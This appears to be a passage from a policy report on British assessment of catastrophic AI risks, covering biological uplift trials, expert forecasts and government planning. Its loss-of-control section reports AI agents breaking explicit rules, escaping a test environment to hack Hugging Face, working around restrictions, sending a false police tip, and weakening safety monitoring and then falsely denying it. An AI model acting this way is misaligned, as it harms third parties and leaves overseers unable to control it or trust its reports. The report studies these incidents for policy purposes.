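The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous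 biological requests.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day. They attempted five harmless tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find out what to do and which materials to ask for. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

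The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, compared with 55% of the internet group. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. The share of people who reached a given step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

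Raman and colleagues proposed treating a gain of 25 percentage points at any stage of an attack as intolerable. For the three core tasks together, the standard 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from about 9 points worse to 6 points better, far below that threshold. For growing cells alone, the gain was about 14 points, and the interval runs from 2 points worse to 29 points better. Because the upper end exceeds the threshold, a larger trial is needed under a cautious reading of the rule.

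Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few people finished that the trial could detect only a very large effect. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The null result is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

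Other features of the trial made the work easier or harder than a real attack would be. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as an attacker would, and they attempted the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and could not study at home, while an attacker might spend a year on it. Many also made little use of the models' abilities. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The preference for YouTube makes sense for manual skills, which people often learn more easily by watching somebody than by reading instructions.

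The trial also exposed a problem with written tests, which are quicker to run. The participants used models that outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet these models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Trained scientists often would, so the result offers little reassurance about experts, who worried Filippa Lentzos more.

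Developers' statements about newer models sound much more worrying. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In OpenAI's framework, a model at this level could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The higher "Critical" level mainly concerns new and highly dangerous threats. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly treats that model as having reached its lower threshold, for weapons that already exist. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

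These ratings are compatible with the trial, which used older models and looked for positive evidence that AI helps. Developers have applied their lower thresholds when they could not rule out that it does. When OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, in July 2025, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A "High" rating therefore does not by itself mean that anyone has demonstrated uplift.

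Independent testers have found less change in biology than in hacking. SecureBio, a non-profit group that studies biological risk, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for about three weeks before its release. It reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model was highly capable, but that changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct step up. It was more concerned about safeguards. With one layer of filters switched off, an early version of the model seldom refused requests for help in evading the checks meant to stop dangerous orders. Versions with full safeguards refused these requests throughout the testing. The findings led OpenAI to supply an updated version, only days before the launch, that refused every such request.

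The newer tests still mostly measure what a model can do on a computer. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one test where the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments and another where it carries out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. These tests give some indication of how useful the model might be to a scientist, but they cannot replace a trial with people in a laboratory.

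### Loss of control

To assess the risk of active loss of control, researchers have to measure what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The evidence about tendencies is much harder to interpret.

Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence up to December 2025 and concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. They also found that models were more often finding loopholes in the tests used to evaluate them.

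AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the same month, was its first public account of such trends. It draws on two years of testing and finds that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. In self-replication tests, the best models' success rate rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI thought these models would probably still fail under real conditions, and had not seen any model try to copy itself unprompted. Some models could deliberately underperform when told to, but AISI found no sign of them doing so without being told. On this evidence, models' abilities were rising quickly, but there was very little sign that they tended to behave in these ways of their own accord.

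Later tests found a mild version of the tendency. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported that AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five sometimes broke the rules. They took shortcuts and sometimes did things that were explicitly prohibited. This falls short of resisting human control, since each model was still trying to complete its assigned task, but it shows that an explicit prohibition does not always stop a model.

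In the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the same kind of behaviour caused harm outside a test. OpenAI's agent escaped its closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Other people disputed the word "rogue" in the headline of *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026). *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In his view, the agent had cheated rather than gone rogue.

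Woodward is right that nothing in this account suggests rebellion or malice, but misalignment requires neither. A system fits the definition fairly well if it pursues its assigned goal by means its developers never intended, as this one did when it broke into Hugging Face.

Several more cases became public in the autumn. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

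On 9 October Anthropic disclosed similar problems in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and everyday work inside the company, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the police in Philadelphia, who marked it as spam. The police objected that it had taken two months for anyone to detect and report the problem. The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is small and fairly old, so an agent with internet access can cause trouble without frontier abilities.

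The case closest to active loss of control came later in October, when OpenAI described two incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An agent that weakens monitoring because it interferes with a task is much less frightening than one that does so to hide, but the two can look the same from the outside, and a false denial makes them harder to tell apart.

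These incidents are good evidence about oversight. Two of the best-funded AI companies failed to keep agents within the companies' own limits, and in some cases the companies or the people affected took months to find out. Developers may also be losing one of their best ways to investigate. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff can read it for signs of what a model is trying to do. According to InfoQ, the OpenAI document that rated GPT-6 Astra as critical for hacking also reported a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning.

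The record is too incomplete to estimate a rate. Nineteen cases could be a high or a negligible number, depending on how many tasks the agents attempted and how many failures went unnoticed. Most of the cases are public because the companies chose to disclose them, so a rise in published cases may partly reflect more disclosure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

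The incidents are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe. Several of the agents escaped human oversight for a while, but the companies could still stop them and cut off their access. There is also no sign that any of them had a lasting aim beyond its assigned task. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to keep acting against people's wishes, survive their attempts to stop it and have the means to do enormous damage. Tests of self-replication bear on whether a system could survive, but the case for the other two conditions rests largely on argument.

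As a result, people can draw different conclusions from the same events. Suppose the incidents of 2026 were three times as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it is not. The three hypothetical advisers who began at 0.1%, 2% and 20% should move to about 0.3%, 6% and 43%. All three are more worried, but they still disagree, and the gap between the second and the third has grown.

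They may also dispute the figure of three. Someone who sees AI as a normal technology would put it close to one, since they would expect immature software with too many permissions to misbehave like this whether or not a catastrophe is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that small failures would come before large ones and give people time to respond, and so far this has happened. Someone who shares Bengio's fears would choose a higher figure, arguing that theorists predicted that systems would treat restrictions as obstacles well before anyone saw it happen. Both readings are reasonable. But a warning that takes two or three months to reach the people affected is less useful than those who favour waiting assume, particularly if models improve as much in half a year as they did on AISI's ranges.

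### Strength of evidence and official attention

Official documents match the evidence best for cyberattack, the AI risk with the most direct link between laboratory results and published judgements of likelihood. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC, which had helped review the range's design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all organisations. In its annual review, the NCSC had already judged that AI was "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

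| Risk | Observed | Measured in tests | Still inference | Place in official documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | More AI-assisted attacks, on old weaknesses | Models defeating a hardened simulated network | Similar success against live defenders | In most documents, often with a likelihood |
| Biological weapons | No publicly known attack | No clear gain for novices with mid-2025 models | Help from newer models, or for experts | MI5's greatest worry about misuse, but only a note in the Chronic Risks Analysis |
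| Loss of control | Agents exceeding their limits, with minor damage | Better self-replication skills, rule-breaking | A system that people cannot stop | Speeches and a departmental register, with no public score |

A World Internet Conference paper, whose writers were mostly based in China, reached a similar view. It found that crime, false information and failures of critical systems had already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remained "insufficiently understood". It still called for developers to set capability thresholds in advance for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse.

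The evidence is thin for both biological weapons and loss of control, but the gaps are different. A dangerous pathogen could clearly kill enormous numbers of people, but it is uncertain whether AI makes an attack more likely. More trials with newer models and more experienced participants could reduce that uncertainty fairly quickly. For loss of control, there is now fairly good evidence that AI agents exceed their limits and that companies notice late. The doubt is about whether a system could escape human control for good, and it is much harder to design a safe experiment to test this.

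British officials give loss of control less space in their planning documents than the evidence now justifies, at least for its milder forms. They published the 2026 register on 14 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so they could hardly have taken it into account. Planners could now base a reasonable worst-case scenario on an agent that escapes its test environment, disrupts a British public service and goes unnoticed for weeks. They could do this without settling whether AI could end human control altogether.

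## Whether experts' probabilities can guide policy

Officials who write a loss-of-control scenario also have to rate its likelihood, and because there is no record of such an event, they can only ask people what they think. Several research groups have systematically asked experts about AI catastrophes. Some people treat the answers as the best estimates available, while others think a government that relies on them is acting on guesses.

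### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

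The researchers listed 24 risks, and participants rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

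Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), a category that includes deception and self-copying, and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), and was about 17% for misaligned AI. With pragmatic measures, these three figures fell to 12%, 12% and 9%, but none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. MIT's summary page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable".

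The panel was probably more worried than AI experts in general. Of the 826 invitees the researchers could track, only 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be unusually concerned. They also acknowledge that they chose people for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasting. Some of the figures also come from few people. The panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place, but only 34 participants claimed expertise in that area.

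### What the experts counted as a catastrophe

A harm reached the top level if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something intangible on a similar scale, such as a global collapse of democracy. But American government agencies generally value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and at that rate a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as losing $100 billion.

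The financial threshold is also much easier to reach. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate would total about $105 billion. AI is responsible for only part of this, but an expert who added up losses over the whole period could foresee a "catastrophe" made up of ordinary frauds. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cost more than that each year.

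Participants gave one set of probabilities for each risk, so nobody can tell how much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks refers to deaths. It might consist of a 20% chance of huge financial losses and a 1% chance of a million deaths, or the reverse. That implies 10,000 expected deaths in the first case and 200,000 in the second, and a health department would prepare very differently for each.

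The count of 18 risks out of 24 is also easy to misread. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the probabilities as if the risks were independent, because the outcomes are probably correlated. If each of the 18 had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that calculation would give about an 85% chance of at least one. Their categories also overlap. An AI system that helped to make a biological weapon would count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the experts were mostly imagining the same few disasters under different headings, the overall probability might be little higher than the largest single figure.

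The survey is good evidence that many specialists consider very large harms possible by 2030. It is much weaker evidence about mass death, which most readers will think of when they read "catastrophic".

### Specialists and trained forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, compared AI specialists with superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Its 169 participants, who also included experts on nuclear weapons and disease, made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster.

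The gap was wider on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Members of each group also disagreed greatly with one another. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less.

In April and May 2023, the organisers held a second, smaller discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other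 than the project's arguments.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. Both groups also thought there was roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. But they disagreed about what would happen next. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of experts' arguments, similarly finds that disputes about existential risk are mainly about what AI will do and cause, not about which outcomes are desirable.

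The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The AI Security Institute's self-replication tests already bear on this question, although the institute thought the models would probably fail under real conditions. Governments that wait for one experiment to produce agreement may therefore wait a long time.

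The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%. The public's figure was 35%.

| Forecast | Outcome caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters |
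|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% (worried group) | 0.12% (mostly superforecasters) |
| Delphi survey, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion lost or a similar harm | 2030 | 21.5% (highest single risk) | Not included |
| Standing panel, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | 70% |

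(The Delphi figure is an average and the others are medians.)

Both groups on the standing panel gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. This implies a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Both figures are lower than the Delphi panel's 21.5% for a single risk by 2030, even though the standing panel's threshold was 50 deaths and the Delphi panel's was a million. The Delphi participants may have been more worried, or thinking of accumulated losses and political harms. In either case, a minister should not take their figure as the probability of a disaster with a million deaths.

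The standing panel's estimates were much lower for a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is slow, the median expert gave this a 0.08% chance of happening by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, those figures rise to 1% and 10%. In a British risk register, 0.08% would get the lowest likelihood score, and 1% is on the line between the second and third. The institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it does not show whether superforecasters still differ sharply from them about the worst outcomes.

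It is also unclear what it means for AI to "cause" a catastrophe. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the forum post that announced the Delphi results (Slattery 2026, *Prioritizing Risks from AI*), asked whether AI had increased these risks or simply become associated with all of them as it spread. On the same point, some members of the standing panel thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, and others disagreed. The first group might count a war in which both armies used AI as caused by AI, even if the war would have happened anyway.

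### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. They accepted that people can assign a probability to a unique event, but they objected that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and nobody can justify these numbers.

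They considered three ways to do so. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents. This needs a reference class, a set of past events similar enough to be a guide. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither helps much in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

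Forecasters can also work from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Forecasters have no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future models will behave.

That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record on elections does not show that a person can predict extinction, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction afterwards. Ordinary scoring also hardly penalises people who exaggerate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a perfect forecaster and a second one who gives the same forecasts, except never a probability below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

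They also gave reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number.

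The argument about reference classes and theory is convincing for extinction. The argument about track records is weaker than it looks, because the two forecasters it compares answer different questions, most of them about fairly likely events. A test could concentrate on rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening, so 300 questions are enough to expose a very large exaggeration. Such a test would still not show that the forecaster's skill extends to AI, which is the more serious problem.

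### What a minister can still learn from forecasts

Replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman (2024) pointed out in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that people who refuse to give a probability still make claims about likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected policies that would make sense only if the risk were "urgent and serious", a phrase readers could take to mean almost anything. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, thought a number would at least make the disagreement clear.

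A decision also implies a limit on the probability of the danger. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 1 and prevents a harm of 100, and there is a 20% chance that the harm comes before any warning. Acting is then better than waiting if the danger has more than about a 5% chance of being real. A minister who accepts those figures and decides to wait is behaving as if the chance is lower than that, even if nobody writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding what to do when the evidence can't settle the question, but a minister who waits is still accepting a risk.

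Numbers also make mistakes easier to find, including one of Hickman's own. She imagined someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of a major AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and who would raise the first estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of raising the estimate to one in a thousand implies a present estimate of at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have caught the error if she had written "negligible" and "somewhat worrying" instead.

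Hickman's other main argument was that changes in a forecast are informative. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. The invasion began on 24 February. But forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and learned within weeks whether they were right. The closest equivalent for AI is a forecast of progress or of smaller harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that within about nine months both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society, which should prompt planners to check assumptions they made in 2025.

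Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind because people can score them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that, if we give estimates of catastrophic risk any weight, we should prefer the forecasting experts' lower ones. The near-term results so far give little support for preferring either group's estimates.

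Ranking risks instead of estimating their probabilities doesn't always show planners which risk to address first. In the Delphi survey, the five most severe risks had average severity scores between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, and the top three were tied. These scores are too close to justify moving money from one risk to another. Comparing whole categories of harm across panels is more useful. For example, both groups on the standing panel most often expected a major AI-driven event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which planners can prepare for now.

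A probability range can also show how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die on which one side definitely has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the upper figure plausibility. It recommends such methods for AI because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. For loss of control, belief would be low and plausibility much higher. This would give a minister an honest summary, but a very wide range would not settle the hardest decisions.

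### Averaging 0.1% and 20%

The risk register asks for one score, so officials who receive several estimates will be tempted to average them. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%, which is close to the two sides' final medians in 2023. The ordinary, or arithmetic, average is

(0.1% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%.

The geometric average multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root:

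√(0.001 × 0.2) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%.

Taking the geometric average of the odds instead of the probabilities gives about 1.6%. With the same estimates from the advisers, the arithmetic average of 10% is about seven times the geometric average of 1.4%. In the register, 10% scores 4 for likelihood and 1.4% scores 3. In the earlier example, where acting was better above about 5%, a government using the arithmetic average would act, while one using the geometric average would wait.

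The arithmetic average is right if the planner thinks each adviser is equally likely to have the correct probability. But it depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the sceptic lowered their estimate from 0.1% to one in a million, the average would still be 10%. The geometric average makes more sense if both advisers are estimating the same true figure and their errors multiply or divide it. But it gives a very confident sceptic great influence, and the same change would reduce it from 1.4% to about 0.04%.

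Specialists have not settled which kind of average to use. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% but warned that "means are misleading" when estimates differ so widely. In the discussion that followed, *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates preferred the geometric average of the odds as a default but accepted that there was a reasonable case for arithmetic averages. The Delphi figures are arithmetic averages, so a worried minority can raise them a good deal. If 20 people in a panel of 100 put a risk at 90% and the other 80 put it at 4%, the average would be about 21%.

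A planner can often avoid choosing an average by checking whether both estimates lead to the same decision. Suppose the catastrophe would cost £1 trillion, and a measure would prevent it completely. The sceptical adviser would support spending up to £1 billion and the worried one up to £200 billion. Both would approve a measure that cost less than £1 billion and reject one that cost more than £200 billion. The choice of average matters only between those limits, where the geometric mean would justify spending up to about £14 billion and the arithmetic mean up to about £100 billion.

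Many measures now under discussion are cheap by this standard. The AI Security Institute costs £66 million a year, or £330 million over five years. If the advisers' estimates cover the same five years, the worried adviser would fund it if it removed at least one six-hundredth of the danger, while the sceptic would fund it only if it removed about a third or more.

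## What being listed changes

A scenario and a score are useful only if somebody acts on them. Britain was badly prepared for Covid-19, even though officials had for years rated pandemic influenza among the country's gravest risks. They had made a department responsible for it, written a national strategy, stockpiled equipment and run a large exercise.

### Planning for the wrong virus

In the 2017 National Risk Register, officials warned that an influenza pandemic could infect up to half the population and kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. In a separate entry for other new infectious diseases, they described a scenario of up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 belonged in the second entry, but it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, which is within the range they had given for influenza.

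The choice of virus affected what planners prepared to do. The government's 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus from spreading. Planners therefore concentrated on treating the sick and coping with deaths, and gave little thought to mass testing or the economic effects of a lockdown. Baroness Hallett's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Ministers virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy the first time they needed it.

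Officials had not even finished preparing for influenza. In 2016 they rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which led to 22 recommendations, and by June 2020 they had completed eight. Some of the staff had moved to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

The listing did help in some ways. After Cygnus, officials drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, and ministers based the Coronavirus Act 2020 on that draft. The stockpile of protective equipment also helped, although it contained no gowns.

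The government has since changed the system. According to the UK Government (2025), the Cabinet Office now jointly leads on every risk that could disrupt the whole country, and has written a plan for each catastrophic one, with indicative thresholds for when it should take charge. The Cabinet Office reports that the pandemic scenario now covers all five routes of transmission, and that in 2025 officials held the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Ministers agreed in 2022 to use several scenarios per risk for some risks, but the Cabinet Office was still reviewing how to do this, with changes due from 2027.

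People planning for AI risks could easily repeat the influenza mistake. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and the government suspects that the attackers used AI tools. If planners based a scenario on that attack, they would assume criminals were responsible and prepare to restore systems from backups and help the police. These preparations would be much less useful against an AI agent that no criminal controlled and that kept interfering with the repairs.

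### A promise of binding rules

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its planned legislation. The risk register already listed AI as a chronic risk when Labour made the promise.

The House of Lords Library traced what happened next. In March 2025 the minister responsible said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public "in due course". In June the Guardian reported that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. By December Liz Kendall, the science secretary, was thinking about specific areas where the government might need to act, "rather than a big all-encompassing bill", and in January 2026 Britain still had no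 AI-specific law.

The next King's Speech, in 2026, did not include an AI bill either. When the House of Lords debated the subject that June, a Labour peer asked why the government had dropped an important policy. Another speaker called it "a manifesto commitment abandoned without explanation". The minister announced no date for an AI bill and pointed instead to a bill that would let companies test new products under relaxed rules.

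### RAND Europe's recommendations

In July 2025 RAND Europe published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, which the government had commissioned. That same month, the government published a Chronic Risks Analysis that did not discuss loss of control. The table compares RAND's main recommendations, as summarised by the House of Lords Library, with the public record up to early December 2026.

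| Recommendation | What has followed |
|---|---|
| Agree a shared definition of loss of control | A one-line description in an October press release |
| Set criteria for detecting it | MPs found in November that risk thresholds were still missing |
| Consider compulsory reporting of incidents | Ministers are considering it, including for near misses |
| Create disclosure channels and protect whistleblowers | MPs found protection insufficient in November |
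| Have developers prepare to escalate and contain incidents | No British legal requirement; officials are planning the government's own response |
| Put safety and alignment research first | Under way, but the AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun this work before the report |

Defining loss of control should have been the government's easiest task. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked how the science department defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Kanishka Narayan said, in a reply that Parallel Parliament reproduces, that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described AISI's research but gave no definition. In response to a second question, about how the government coordinated its preparations across departments, he repeated his answer word for word and named no mechanism.

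At least on paper, the science department had set up a Central AI Risk Function in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on AI risks, including loss of control. Narayan may have had a reason for leaving it out of his answer, but a hospital manager reading that answer would not have known whom to call.

The October description, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), refers to loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". This covers the active form fairly well but leaves out the passive form, in which oversight lapses because people stop checking, without any system evading it.

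Ministers later moved in the direction RAND Europe had proposed, and the proposals may have had some influence. But commissioning the report had not made the work urgent, since most of the movement came in October 2026, more than a year after the report and only a few months after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.

### Recognition as a goal

More than 125 parliamentarians support a ControlAI campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). In January, ControlAI had the support of just over 100.

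Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign, told Ahmed that success would mean recognition, guardrails and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. These aims may conflict. A government that accepted the threat could restrict the most powerful systems, as ControlAI wants, or it could decide that Britain must build its own before a rival does. Formal recognition would not determine which course it took, so the campaign's proposals for legislation matter more.

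Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave his AI minister a place at cabinet meetings. He also set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, who as Chief Scientific Adviser had told peers that looking only two years ahead gives the wrong answer. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported on 8 October that the government was struggling to decide how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

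On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He read out the main conclusion of a letter he had received from AISI's directors, which the institute published that day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

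"Could" gives no probability, but "highly uncertain" shows how firmly the directors hold their view, which earlier British warnings about loss of control did not. Burnham acted on the directors' view despite their uncertainty. This is weak precaution in practice, because he treated the lack of evidence for safety as a reason to start work without waiting for proof of danger.

The Prime Minister will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under its four principles, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check developers' work, and AI would serve the public and be kept from bad actors. AISI will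 publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

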